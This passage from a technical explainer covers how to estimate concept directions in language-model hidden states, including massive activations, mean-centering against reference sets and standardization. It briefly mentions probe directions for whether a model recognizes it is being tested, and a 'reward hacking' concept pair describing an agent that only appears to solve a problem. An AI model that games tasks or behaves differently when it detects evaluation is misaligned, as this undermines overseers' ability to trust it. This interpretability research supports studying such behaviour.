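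Leaving out the affected tokens can prevent the problem. Delisle and Tan also tested Qwen Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models. On all tokens, the unexplained share of variance was 92 to 220 times as high outside the first component as it was overall. After they removed hidden states longer than a multiple of the median length, about 0.8% of the total, the ratio was about 1.03. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all gave this result, so the exact threshold didn't matter much.

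### A bound on the first singular value

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long hidden state must produce a dominant direction. Put the hidden states of one text into the rows of a matrix, starting with the first token x₀. The square of the matrix's largest singular value, σ₁², is the largest value that Σ (w · xᵢ)² can take for any unit vector w. Let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens, θᵢ the angle between x₀ and xᵢ, and

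α = (1/R) Σ |xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ (over all tokens except the first),

which is 0 if the other tokens are perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if they all lie on the same line. Then

σ₁² ≥ |x₀|² + αR.

The proof uses the direction of x₀ as w. Along this direction, the first token contributes |x₀|² and each other token contributes |xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ. These contributions sum to the right-hand side, so the maximum over all directions must be at least as large.

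Dividing by the sum of all squared lengths gives the share of the first direction,

p₁ ≥ (c + α)/(c + 1), where c = |x₀|²/R.

In the nine-vector example, |x₀|² is 1,000,000, R is 1,016 and α is 0.787. The value of σ₁² equals its bound of 1,000,800, and p₁ is 99.98%.

The bound applies to uncentered data, but by the same argument, the largest squared singular value of the centered matrix is at least (T − 1)Δ²/T, which is close to Δ² in a long text. A large p₁ doesn't prove that a text contains massive activations, because the eight vectors without the first token still have a p₁ of 100/127 ≈ 0.79 from the offset alone.

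To compare the theory with real models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed the entropy of the squared singular values, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is direction j's share of their sum. Entropy is 0 when one direction has the entire sum and rises as the shares become more equal. They ran 7,500 math problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Entropy dropped below 0.5 bits at the layers where the first token's length increased by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bounds were nearly exact and |x₀|² was much larger than αR, so the first token's length accounted for almost all of σ₁².

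The first token's length matters only relative to the lengths of the other tokens. In Gemma-7B, the first token is long from the start, and the imbalance arises because the other tokens become shorter.

The paper also tests whether massive activations cause the low entropy. In the LLaMA3-8B experiment that eliminated the attention sinks, entropy also stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the first token's activation vector stayed no more than twice as long as the others. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their massive activations over several layers. Removing the feed-forward contribution in one of those layers only partly reversed the drop in entropy, while removing it in all of them eliminated the drop.

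This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest that models use massive activations to compress information. The entropy is weak evidence for that, because a single row of the matrix can lower it even if the other rows stay the same. In the example, adding the first token raises p₁ from 79% to 99.98% without changing the eight ordinary hidden states.

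The proof considers one token with a massive activation, while many models have several. These tokens have large values in the same coordinates and in nearly fixed ratios, so they mostly contribute to the same dominant direction rather than producing several.

### All-but-the-top

Instead of leaving out tokens, we can remove the dominant components. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed this for static word vectors such as those of word2vec and GloVe. Their method subtracts the mean μ from every word vector v, runs PCA on the results, and removes the first D components u₁, …, u_D:

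v′ = (v − μ) − Σ (uᵢ · (v − μ)) uᵢ.

They recommend a D of about d/100, which is 3 for the usual 300 dimensions.

The algorithm in the paper has v instead of v − μ inside the sum. Implementing it as written adds an offset of −Σ (uᵢ · μ)uᵢ to every vector. If the first component is a rogue dimension with a mean of 180, like the one in XLNet, every processed vector has a value of about −180 in that dimension. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) restates the method with centered vectors, which avoids the offset.

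Mu and Viswanath found that the mean vector's length was between about a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. After centering, around 10 of the 300 components had much more variance than the rest. They compared cosines between word vectors with human similarity ratings on seven data sets. Removing the mean and the top components raised the correlation (times 100) by an average of 2.4 points for GloVe and 1.0 for word2vec, though GloVe's fell by 2.6 points on one data set. On sentence similarity, the average score rose from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec.

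The method raised overall scores by only 0.3 points for GloVe and 0.5 for word2vec on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "Chicago" as "Texas" does to "Houston". Solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, and Mu and Viswanath suggest that this already cancels the mean and part of the dominant components. We should expect similarly small gains for a difference of means when the two sets of examples are well matched.

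These results are from static word vectors, and the d/100 rule may not suit hidden states. The rule would remove 41 components for a model with 4,096 dimensions. If massive activations cause the problem, most of the excess variance is in one component, and there is no comparable reason to remove the other 40. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-type models in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*. Combining all-but-the-top with standardization gave the best results on word-level tasks, but standardization alone was better for classifying sentences.

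### Whether a removed component carries the concept

The original justification for all-but-the-top depends on what the top components represent. Mu and Viswanath found that the first two largely reflected word frequency, which is arguably irrelevant to a word's meaning. In hidden states, a top component could instead reflect the concept we are looking for.

This is most likely when we run PCA on the concept examples themselves. If half of them are positive and half negative, the difference between the two means adds a variance of |δ|²/4 along δ. If the concept in the eight-vector example had the values ±6 instead of ±1, its variance would be 36, more than the outlier dimension's 25, and all-but-the-top with D = 1 would delete the concept. It is safer to compute the components from a broad sample of text. Mu and Viswanath make a related distinction between their components, which come from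 the whole vocabulary, and an earlier method whose top direction could capture what the texts in one data set have in common.

A component can also mix the concept with something else. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined which vocabulary tokens score highest along the top ten components in three models. The top tokens at one end of the directions included words such as "reasoning" and "rationale", while those at the other end included both expressions of agreement, such as "indeed" and "correct", and unrelated programming terms. Removing these components would remove part of the sycophancy signal along with the noise.

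To test for this, we can estimate δ separately from two halves of the labeled examples. If the estimates are δ_A and δ_B, the share of the direction that lies in the removed components is about

Σ (uᵢ · δ_A)(uᵢ · δ_B) / (δ_A · δ_B).

Random errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero, while a real difference between the classes appears in both halves. If the share is near 0, removing the components loses little of that difference. A large share means the components contain a repeatable difference between the classes, but it could still come from a confounder such as text length, so we should also compare how well the direction classifies new, matched examples before and after the removal.

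If the direction is for steering, we can split it into the part we removed and the part that remains, scale both to the same length, and steer with each separately. Delisle and Tan did something similar with sparse autoencoder features in four models. Deleting only the part of each feature outside the first principal component did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature.

Their other results suggest that the first component contains little information about some common concepts. They trained one set of autoencoders normally and another on hidden states with the first component removed. Classifiers based on 20 features from each set had nearly the same accuracy on sentiment, news topics and emotion. Average accuracy over four tasks differed by less than one percentage point in every model, although differences on single tasks ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points. Removing the component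 could still lose information about other concepts, or in models where the component has a different cause.

A component may be necessary for the model to run even if it contains no useful information. Delisle and Tan therefore add the first component and the mean back before they return a reconstructed hidden state to the model. This approach disrupted the model's predictions up to 44% less than a standard autoencoder with the same number of active features. We should likewise apply all-but-the-top only to the stored copies of activations that we use for the estimate.

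### PCA on paired differences

Some researchers steer with the first principal component of paired differences, a method that *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also tests. Here the mean of the differences estimates the concept direction. If each difference is δ plus a zero-mean error, the second-moment matrix of the differences is the covariance of the errors plus δδᵀ. Centering removes δδᵀ, so PCA returns the direction in which the differences vary most. In the eight-vector example, if all pairs differ only in the concept, every difference is (0, 0, 2, 0), and centering makes them all zero.

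*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two PCA variants. One applies PCA to the raw differences, so its result depends on whether the PCA function centers them. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which gives half the difference and its negative. These average to zero, so further centering has no effect and δδᵀ remains. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so EasySteer flips the component if the positive examples project lower on average than the negative ones.

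Neither variant protects against outlier dimensions. If the two members of each pair have independent values of ±5 in dimension 2, their difference in that dimension has a variance of 50, while the concept contributes only 2² = 4. The first component then points along dimension 2, no matter how many pairs we use. But if we take the difference of means instead, the error in dimension 2 shrinks as we add pairs, to about 0.7 with 100 pairs.

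## Subtracting the mean of a reference set

A difference of means requires examples without the property, and researchers don't always have them. For example, a collection of fantasy stories has no obvious opposite, and neither does a set of prompts that pair countries with their capitals. The mean hidden state of such a collection consists mostly of the shared offset, so researchers subtract the mean hidden state of a reference set, which is a sample of other texts. The resulting direction depends on which texts they choose.

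### Mean-centering with positive examples only

Jorgensen and colleagues derive the method from the decomposition x = b + a f + v. Write ā and v̄ for the averages of a and v over the target examples, and a₀ and v̄₀ for their averages over the reference texts. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

μ_target − μ_ref = (ā − a₀) f + (v̄ − v̄₀).

Subtracting the reference mean cancels the offset b, just as subtracting one class mean from another does. To get the concept direction, Jorgensen and colleagues assume that the other variation in the target examples averages out to zero and that the mean of a sample of training text is approximately b. If some reference texts also express the concept, they do little harm, because a₀ then shortens the vector without changing its direction.

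The first assumption can fail because there are too few examples, or because the examples have something else in common. More data fixes only the first problem. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) estimated directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts from synthetic stories. Two independent estimates of the same direction had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 with 8 stories per side, and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. But if all the target stories are short and by the same author, v̄ contains shortness and that author's style no matter how many stories there are.

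In the eight-vector example, subtracting the overall mean (10, 0, 0, 0) from the target mean (10, 0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and raises the target mean's cosine with the concept direction from 0.0995 to 1.

The offset also does something specific when it remains in a steering vector. Adding β times the uncentered target mean to a hidden state x = b + a f + v gives

(1 + β) b + (a + βā) f + v.

The next layer normalizes this vector, so only the proportions of its components matter. Relative to the offset, v has shrunk by a factor of 1 + β. For example, adding (10, 0, 1, 0) to (10, 5, −1, 1) gives (20, 5, 0, 1), which points the same way as (10, 2.5, 0, 0.5). This moves the concept's component from −1 to 0 as intended, but it also halves the other information about the text relative to the offset. Adding the centered vector (0, 0, 1, 0) instead gives (10, 5, 0, 1), which changes only the concept's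 component.

Large multipliers make this much worse. In one experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues multiplied centered vectors by 60. With an uncentered mean, that multiplier would shrink the text's own variation, relative to the offset, to 1/61 of its original strength.

### The experiments of 2023

Jorgensen and colleagues tested the method on models that are small or old by current standards. Their reference set was 200 texts, each under 500 tokens, from an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. For the genre experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 stories each of fantasy, science fiction and sports.

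The best-known result is from layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, where the ranked vocabulary lists were the same for all three genres before centering. Layer 40 gave similar lists, with "massive", "unthinkable" and "enormous" near the top for every genre before the reference mean was subtracted. At layer 1, the uncentered lists already differed between genres, but most of their words had little connection to the genre, such as "mine" and "mad" for fantasy. The earlier post by ojorgensen labels a centered fantasy list beginning with "Elven", "warrior" and "jewel" as layer 29, while the paper labels the same list as layer 1. One of the labels is probably wrong, but the centered words fit the genre either way.

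In a second experiment, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments. The steering vectors came from affectionate paragraphs, with and without centering; from non-toxic comments, with centering; and from "love" minus "hate". Two classifiers scored the continuations for toxicity and positive sentiment. The centered vector from the affectionate paragraphs gave the least toxic and most positive continuations. The vector from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, as expected from its target examples. Jorgensen and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately to minimise toxicity, so the results compare the methods at their best settings rather than at equal strength.

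They also steered stories from one genre to another, and words typical of the new genre became more frequent. But they compared these results only with unsteered text, so the experiment doesn't show how much centering contributed.

The clearest numbers come from function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. The simplest function vector is the average of the hidden states over prompts that contain several solved examples. Jorgensen and colleagues added such averages to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and tested it on six tasks without any examples in the prompt. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the uncentered average and 45.7% with the centered one. Most of the gain came from country–capital pairs and English–French translation, while antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals improved only a little.

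Centering improved accuracy at most but not all layers of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy was highest, but differences between layers in average cosine did not seem to predict the gain.

Judging by the formulas, one reason may be that anisotropy depends on the size of the offset relative to all other variation, while the quality of a target mean depends on its size relative to the concept. If the outlier dimension in the eight-vector example had the values ±50 instead of ±5, the average cosine would fall from 0.79 to 0.04. The raw target mean would still be (10, 0, 1, 0), and centering would be just as necessary.

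The term "mean-centering" has since acquired a second meaning. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* uses it for the difference between the means of the positive and negative examples, citing Jorgensen and colleagues. Computing this vector requires negative examples but no separate reference set. When every example is paired, the vector equals the average of the paired differences, which the same paper lists as another method.

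### What each reference removes

Suppose the target examples are positive film reviews. Besides b, their mean contains a part m shared by all texts about films in this format, a part o for the expression of an opinion, and a part p for the positive content. The mean of negative reviews has a negative part n in place of p, and the mean of neutral film descriptions contains only b and m.

| Reference set | Mean of the reference set | What remains of the target mean |
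|---|---|---|
| general training text | b | m + o + p |
| neutral film texts in the same format | b + m | o + p |
| negative reviews | b + m + o + n | p − n |
| average of the three class means | b + m + ⅔o + ⅓(p + n) | ⅓o + ⅔p − ⅓n |

Subtracting the mean of general text removes the least. In ojorgensen's example with the sports stories, it left in features common to stories, so the top words included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suit dramatic fiction as much as sports. Subtracting the mean of stories in different genres instead produced "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

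General text is still a reasonable reference set when the direction should describe a whole collection, including its style and format, but it is a poor one for isolating a single property of that collection.

The average of class means is useful when a data set covers several concepts, because it gives every class equal weight, whereas the mean of all examples moves towards the largest class. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared subtracting the average of class means with subtracting the mean of a single set of concept-free texts. They used AxBench, a steering benchmark with many concepts, and the average of class means gave better steering vectors in all three models. Their reported differences imply that changing the reference alone added about 0.17 to 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Their complete method also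 projects the vector onto directions along which the target class varies more than the others. It works nearly as well with 5 to 10 additional concepts as with 20, but performance declined with 50.

When the reference is the average of only a few class means, subtracting it makes unrelated concepts look opposed. Suppose K unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions of equal length. Subtracting the average of all K means from each mean gives any two of them a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts and −0.1 for eleven. Comparisons between concepts should therefore use a reference from other classes, or from enough classes to make this effect negligible.

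Subtracting a mean can also remove part of the concept itself if the mean comes only from positive examples. These examples all have the property, so their mean does too, and subtracting it leaves only the differences between them. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* extracts 20 directions from positive examples alone and measures how much of the difference between positive and negative text in a new domain lies within those directions. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, the share was 52% when the examples were centered on their own mean and 78% when they were centered on a point shared with the negative examples. In OLMo-3-7B, the shares were 22% and 48%. For political stance, the choice of center made little difference.

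### Baseline words

For single-word concepts, many recent studies use about 100 unrelated words as the reference set. The method comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which tests whether models detect vectors that researchers inject into their hidden states. According to Wybitul and colleagues, Lindsey puts each word into the prompt "Tell me about {word}", records the hidden state at the last token, and subtracts the average hidden state for the reference words in the same prompt.

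Studies use different tokens and prompts. Wybitul and colleagues present the word on its own as a user's message and average over the word's own tokens, because in early layers later tokens still contain little information about the word. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also uses the word's own tokens, but places the word after "Here is a word:" and uses 99 baseline words. Any of these choices can work as long as the target and baseline words have the same prompt and token position.

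Subtracting the baseline mean cancels what comes from the surrounding sentence, the word's position and the fact that the model is processing a word in such a prompt. The difference contains everything that distinguishes the word from the average baseline word. For "Jupiter", this includes being a planet, but also being a proper name. Grammatical number can matter too. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) uses plural nouns such as "Satellites" and "Trumpets" among its concepts, while Wybitul and colleagues converted Lindsey's baseline words to the singular to use them as a reference for their own words.

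A hundred words are enough to keep the random error small. Suppose the baseline words vary as much as the concept words, with an average squared distance s² from the true mean. The average of n baseline words then misses that mean by an error with squared length s²/n. The same error enters every concept vector, so two unrelated concepts have an expected cosine of

(s²/n) / (s² + s²/n) = 1/(n + 1).

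This is 0.01 for 100 words, 0.09 for 10 and 0.5 for a single word. A single control prompt is therefore useful only if it matches the target in nearly everything except the property. In one example, Lindsey estimates an "all caps" vector from one prompt in capital letters and one control prompt.

Subtracting the mean over baseline words centers the concept vectors but doesn't even out their variance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows Lindsey's recipe for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B and finds that the first principal component of the resulting vectors, scaled to equal length, holds 18.4% of the variance. By the formula for the effective dimension, chance cosines between centered vectors are then typically at least about 0.18, whereas they would be below 0.02 (1/√d) if the variance were even. The component also seems to be meaningful, since a closely aligned direction runs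 from words such as "facts" and "knowledge" to words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". Two concept vectors can therefore look similar just because their words are equally definite.

### Against an opposite or against an absence

In the table of film reviews, the neutral texts and the negative reviews both have the right format and topic, but subtracting their means gives different directions. Suppose one coordinate represents whether a text expresses an opinion and another represents whether the opinion is positive. Positive reviews are then at (1, 1), negative ones at (1, −1) and neutral texts at (0, 0). Subtracting the neutral mean from the positive mean gives (1, 1), while subtracting the negative mean gives (0, 2). The cosine between these directions is 0.71.

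The two directions also rank texts differently. Along (0, 2), positive reviews score 2, neutral texts 0 and negative reviews −2. Along (1, 1), positive reviews score 2, but neutral texts and negative reviews both score 0. A detector that uses (1, 1) could not distinguish an angry review from a plot summary. Steering in the opposite direction to (1, 1) would make the text less opinionated as well as more negative.

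The choice of opposite also matters, because contrasting the same concept with different opposites can give different directions. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat each concept and its opposite as one unit. For example, their pair "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" contrasts an agent that solves a problem with one that only appears to. Pairing "genuine goal pursuit" with laziness would probably give a different direction.

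The better contrast depends on the purpose. *The Geometry of Conceptors* finds that filters fitted to opposite poles amplify both poles more consistently than filters fitted to presence and absence. These filters retain many directions at different strengths, so the result may not apply to a single vector. But the result is consistent with the example above, in which only the contrast with an opposite separates negative text from neutral text. For a concept without a natural opposite, a matched neutral set avoids adding a second concept.

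### The error from a wrong reference

If the reference mean is b − e instead of the true offset b, subtracting it leaves the error e in every vector. For example, if the true offset is (10, 0, 0, 0) and the reference mean is (9, 0, 0, 0), the estimates for two unrelated concepts, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.5 instead of 0, and each estimate is 45 degrees from its own concept.

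In general, if the two concept vectors have the same length |f| and are perpendicular to each other and to e, the false cosine is

|e|² / (|f|² + |e|²).

The size of the offset doesn't appear in this formula. In the example, an error of only 10% of the offset is as long as the concept vector itself. To keep the false cosine below 0.05, the error must be less than about 0.23 times the length of the concept vector, or 2.3% of the offset.

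Sampling alone can cause an error of this size. The eight hidden states have an average squared distance of 27 from their mean, so the average of 27 random draws from them typically misses the true mean by 1. Reaching the 2.3% would take more than 500 draws. A larger reference set reduces random errors but not mismatches between the target and reference texts.

The most obvious mismatch is a difference in template. If the target prompts are questions in a chat format and the reference set consists of web pages, e contains the difference between chats and web pages, and so does every concept direction estimated this way. The function vectors of Jorgensen and colleagues probably have this problem, since their target prompts were lists of solved examples and their reference was ordinary text. Centering still improved them, so an imperfect reference can be much better than none.

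Text length matters whenever an average includes the first token, because that token's massive activations weigh more in short texts than in long ones. The 2023 experiments averaged over all positions, and their stories were at most ten lines long, while the reference texts could have up to 499 tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues leave out the first 50 tokens of every story, which also removes passages where the story may not have expressed its concept yet.

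Even within the same prompt, taking the mean and the vector at different token positions causes an error. The last token of a chat prompt often marks the start of the assistant's turn, and its typical hidden state differs from that of a noun in the middle of a sentence. Subtracting a mean over nouns from a vector at the turn marker would leave the difference between the two kinds of token in the result.

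A mismatch in language has the same effect. If the target texts are French and the reference texts are English, the result includes the difference between French and English text. A French reference set removes this error, while a bilingual one only halves it, because its mean lies midway between the two languages.

The same choice arises between text and images. Zeng and colleagues subtract the midpoint between the two modalities, which leaves half the difference between them in every vector, with opposite signs for text and images. Wybitul and colleagues subtract a separate baseline for images, the average hidden state over the patches of a plain grey image. Subtracting the midpoint preserves the gap between text and images for study, while separate baselines are better for comparing what a word and an image mean.

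### Format differences between two sides

Subtracting one mean from another removes only what the two sets share, so a difference in format stays in the estimate. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as common differences between positive and negative prompts. The problem also arises in *AmbiSteer* (2026), which contrasts answers that acknowledge a question's ambiguity with answers that assume one interpretation, since the two kinds of answer can differ a great deal in length and wording. As an alternative, it presents both answers as options in one multiple-choice prompt, so the contrasted texts differ only in the final letter. The letter assigned to each kind of answer then has to vary across examples, or the direction will represent the difference between "A" and "B".

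Scherbakov and colleagues show that format matters little when it is the same on both sides of the comparison. They presented each story in five formats, including as plain text, as a user's message and as an assistant's answer. At layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, the directions from different formats had average cosine similarities of roughly 0.92 to 0.97. Two of the formats named both concepts in the prompt, but that text was identical on both sides, and they averaged activations only over the story.

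Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied the opposite case, where the two sides differ in wording. The directions were meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël wrote six prompts that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, placed the same tasks in all of them, and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs in ten models. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37.

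According to Noël, 27.3% of the variance in these directions is common to all combinations, 39.9% depends on the wording of the evaluation prompt and 31.5% on the wording of the other one. The average of 0.37 includes combinations that have one prompt in common. For two directions with no prompt in common, the shares imply a cosine of about 0.27. They also indicate how much it would help to average over several wordings. With k wordings on each side, two independent averages would have a cosine of about

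0.273 / (0.273 + 0.714/k),

which is 0.70 for six wordings and reaches 0.9 at about 24. Adding more tasks would change almost nothing, because one task was already enough to recover the direction for a given pair of prompts with a cosine of 0.99.

Changing only the reference side can reverse a conclusion. Noël measured how well the directions separated test prompts from real user requests in four Qwen2.5 models and correlated the score with model size. Noël kept the same evaluation prompt and paired it with three different ordinary-use prompts, which gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Larger models could therefore look either more or less aware of being tested, depending on the wording of the reference. A correlation over four models is a weak measure, but the trends were largely the same when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scored prompts.

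*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates context from format with a two-by-two design. Each prompt comes from either an evaluation or ordinary use, and is written in either a rigid benchmark format or casual language. The usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user requests changes both factors at once. With all four groups, we can subtract the ordinary-use mean from the evaluation mean within each format, then average the two differences. This cancels the effect of format if it is the same in both contexts.

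An uneven mix of classes has the same effect as a difference in format. Suppose a share q₊ of the positive examples and q₋ of the negative ones belong to class A, and the rest to class B. The direction then contains the term (q₊ − q₋)(μ_A − μ_B). *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this for vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures. If nearly all failures occur on questions that share the same correct label, the vector mainly represents a preference for the other label. Balancing the classes within both the positive and negative examples makes the term zero.

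Xenos and colleagues introduced such an imbalance on purpose. When about 90% of the examples came from one topic, the concept direction computed relative to the average of class means had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The reference was the same kind of average with and without the imbalance, so the drop came from the examples.

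### Choosing and testing a reference

The safest approach is to build the reference set from the target examples, changing only the property and keeping the template, language, approximate length and topic. Scherbakov and colleagues do this by having a language model write a common setup and then two stories that continue it in opposite ways. If that isn't possible, examples of other concepts in the same template are the next best choice, and general text is the last resort. The layer, token position and rule for leaving out tokens must also be the same for both sets.

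The next step is to compute the direction with several references. Two references with means r₁ and r₂ give directions that differ by exactly r₁ − r₂, so the length of this difference can be compared with the length of the direction. If it is a tenth as long, the angle between the two directions is at most about 6 degrees. If it is as long as the direction, the choice of reference matters as much as the concept. Agreement between references is informative only if they differ in ways that could affect the direction. Five samples of web text will give similar directions even if all of them are wrong for chat prompts.

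Random halves have the same limitation, as Noël's 0.9995 shows, so it is better to test the direction on a template, language or genre left out of the estimate. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) applies this idea to steering. It builds separate vectors from open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and multiple-choice questions, then uses all three to steer the same task.

A direction can classify new examples well and still be poorly estimated. Scherbakov and colleagues estimated directions from only 8 stories per side. For a typical concept, a positive story scored higher than a negative one along these directions in 81% to 93% of random pairs, but two such directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

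The last check is to compare steering with the centered and uncentered vectors. The steering strengths need care because, in the eight-vector example, the uncentered vector (10, 0, 1, 0) is about ten times as long as the centered vector (0, 0, 1, 0). With the same multiplier, both add the same amount of the concept. If they are scaled to the same length instead, the uncentered vector adds only about a tenth as much and will almost certainly look weaker.

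A fair test therefore applies each vector at a range of strengths and compares how strongly the concept appears at the same level of fluency. On two of their benchmarks, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect among settings where fluency and relevance both exceed 85%.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* expresses steering strengths as multiples of the median hidden-state length so that they are comparable across layers. A few tokens with massive activations barely affect this median. Steering with the reference mean alone, scaled to the same length, also helps. If this changes the output as much as the uncentered vector does, the offset is responsible for the effect. Centering did not help at every layer of GPT-J, so the comparison has to use the layer where the direction will be applied.

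## Rescaling dimensions before estimating a direction

Subtracting a reference mean from the activations doesn't change a difference of means or the variance of any coordinate. An outlier dimension can therefore still dominate the estimated direction if the examples are slightly imbalanced.

Suppose we have four positive examples from the eight-vector family. Three have the value +5 in the outlier dimension and one has −5, while the values in the negative set average to zero. The difference of means is then (0, 2.5, 2, 0), which is 51 degrees from the concept direction (a cosine of 0.625). Such an imbalance is common, since four random examples split three to one or worse in 10 of 16 cases.

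More examples reduce the error, but slowly. In a coordinate with standard deviation σₖ, the difference between the means of n positive and n negative examples has a typical random error of

σₖ √(2/n).

Bringing this below a tenth of the concept's difference of 2 takes 50 examples per side in an ordinary dimension but 1,250 in the outlier dimension.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes the typical error the same everywhere. With standard deviations of 5, 1 and 1, the difference becomes (0, 0.5, 2, 0), whose cosine with the concept direction is 0.970, an angle of 14 degrees. (Full covariance whitening also removes correlations between coordinates.)

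This is standardization, which earlier made the cosines between words agree better with human ratings. It also helps when we compare two estimated directions. The estimates (0, 1.4, 2, 0) and (0, 1.4, 0, 2) of two unrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.33 because they share an error in the outlier dimension. After standardization, the cosine is 0.02. Both directions must be standardized with the same standard deviations, or the cosine depends on two different scales.

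### Which standard deviations to use

The standard deviations should come from activations at the same layer over a broad sample of text, excluding tokens with massive activations. The sample doesn't need to be huge, since 100 independent tokens give a standard deviation to within about 7% for normally distributed values.

The concept examples are a worse source for estimating the variances, because in a balanced set a difference of δₖ between the class means adds δₖ²/4 to the variance of coordinate k. The standardized difference therefore cannot exceed 2, however well the coordinate separates the classes. As a result, a coordinate that separates the classes perfectly gets nearly the same weight as one that separates them very well but not perfectly.

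The choice of text can matter as much in real models. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) measured the variance of single coordinates in Gemma-2-2B on exam questions from different subjects. Coordinate 2106, which responds to words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", had a variance of 80 on biology questions and 34 on mathematics questions. Standardizing with the biology questions would shrink this coordinate about 1.5 times as much as standardizing with the mathematics questions, so a biology direction would lose part of its signal.

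### Returning to the original coordinates

Standardizing a hidden state x gives z = S⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the mean and S is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. This turns the difference of means δ into S⁻¹δ. The next step depends on how the direction will be used.

To read a concept, we take the dot product of the direction with z:

(S⁻¹δ) · z = (S⁻²δ) · (x − μ).

A direction that reads unstandardized hidden states therefore has to be divided by the standard deviations a second time, which gives (0, 0.1, 2, 0). To steer, we move z by β S⁻¹δ and convert the result back to x. The conversion multiplies by the standard deviations, so

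x′ = x + β S S⁻¹δ = x + βδ.

The two factors cancel, and the steering vector is again (0, 2.5, 2, 0). Standardization has changed nothing.

The second division is easy to forget when reading. The table shows three directions applied to two unstandardized hidden states, one negative and one positive. A correct direction should give the positive state a higher score.

| Direction | (10, 5, −1, 1), negative | (10, −5, 1, 1), positive |
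|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5, 2, 0), original | 10.5 | −10.5 |
| (0, 0.5, 2, 0), divided once | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0.1, 2, 0), divided twice | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The direction that we divided only once has a cosine of 0.970 with the concept, but it ranks these two examples in the wrong order because it is meant for standardized hidden states, in which the outlier values are ±1 rather than ±5.

Reading and steering need opposite conversions because, as Yao and colleagues argue, probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object.

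For reading, there is a good argument for dividing by σₖ twice to give noisy coordinates less weight, even if the difference in the outlier dimension is real. If the coordinates vary independently, weights proportional to δₖ/σₖ², with σₖ measured within each class, maximize the distance between the two class means relative to the spread around them.

### Whether to rescale a steering vector

Some people might prefer to steer with the standardized vector (0, 0.5, 2, 0) without converting it back. This is a different intervention from adding the difference of means, and whether it is better depends on where the 2.5 came from.

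If the difference of 2.5 in the outlier dimension came from an unlucky sample, shrinking it removes an error, and the standardized vector contains more of the concept per unit of length, 0.97 units instead of 0.625. If the property really shifts the outlier dimension by 2.5, the original vector is the right displacement, and the standardized one leaves out four fifths of that shift, which later layers may depend on.

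Dividing a component by its dimension's standard deviation doesn't account for sample size. If the standard deviation is 5, the component shrinks by a factor of five whether the estimate rests on four examples or four thousand. Comparing the component with its typical random error is more informative because that error depends on the number of examples. With four random examples per side, the error is 5 × √(2/4) ≈ 3.5, so a component of 2.5 is no evidence of a real shift. With 400 per side, the error is about 0.35, and the same component is about seven times the error. Chance is then not a plausible explanation, though a confounder such as text length could still be responsible.

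The original vector may also do less harm than its angle suggests. Its component in the outlier dimension is only half a standard deviation, while its component in the concept dimension is two. The concept still has most of the effect if later layers respond to each coordinate relative to its usual variation, but the outlier dimension has more if they respond to raw values. The geometry of the hidden states alone can't show which is true, so the reliable way to compare the two vectors is to steer with both over a range of strengths.

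### Dropping and clipping dimensions

Dropping the outlier dimension turns the estimate into (0, 0, 2, 0), which is exactly right in the example. But it also discards any part of the concept that the dimension contains.

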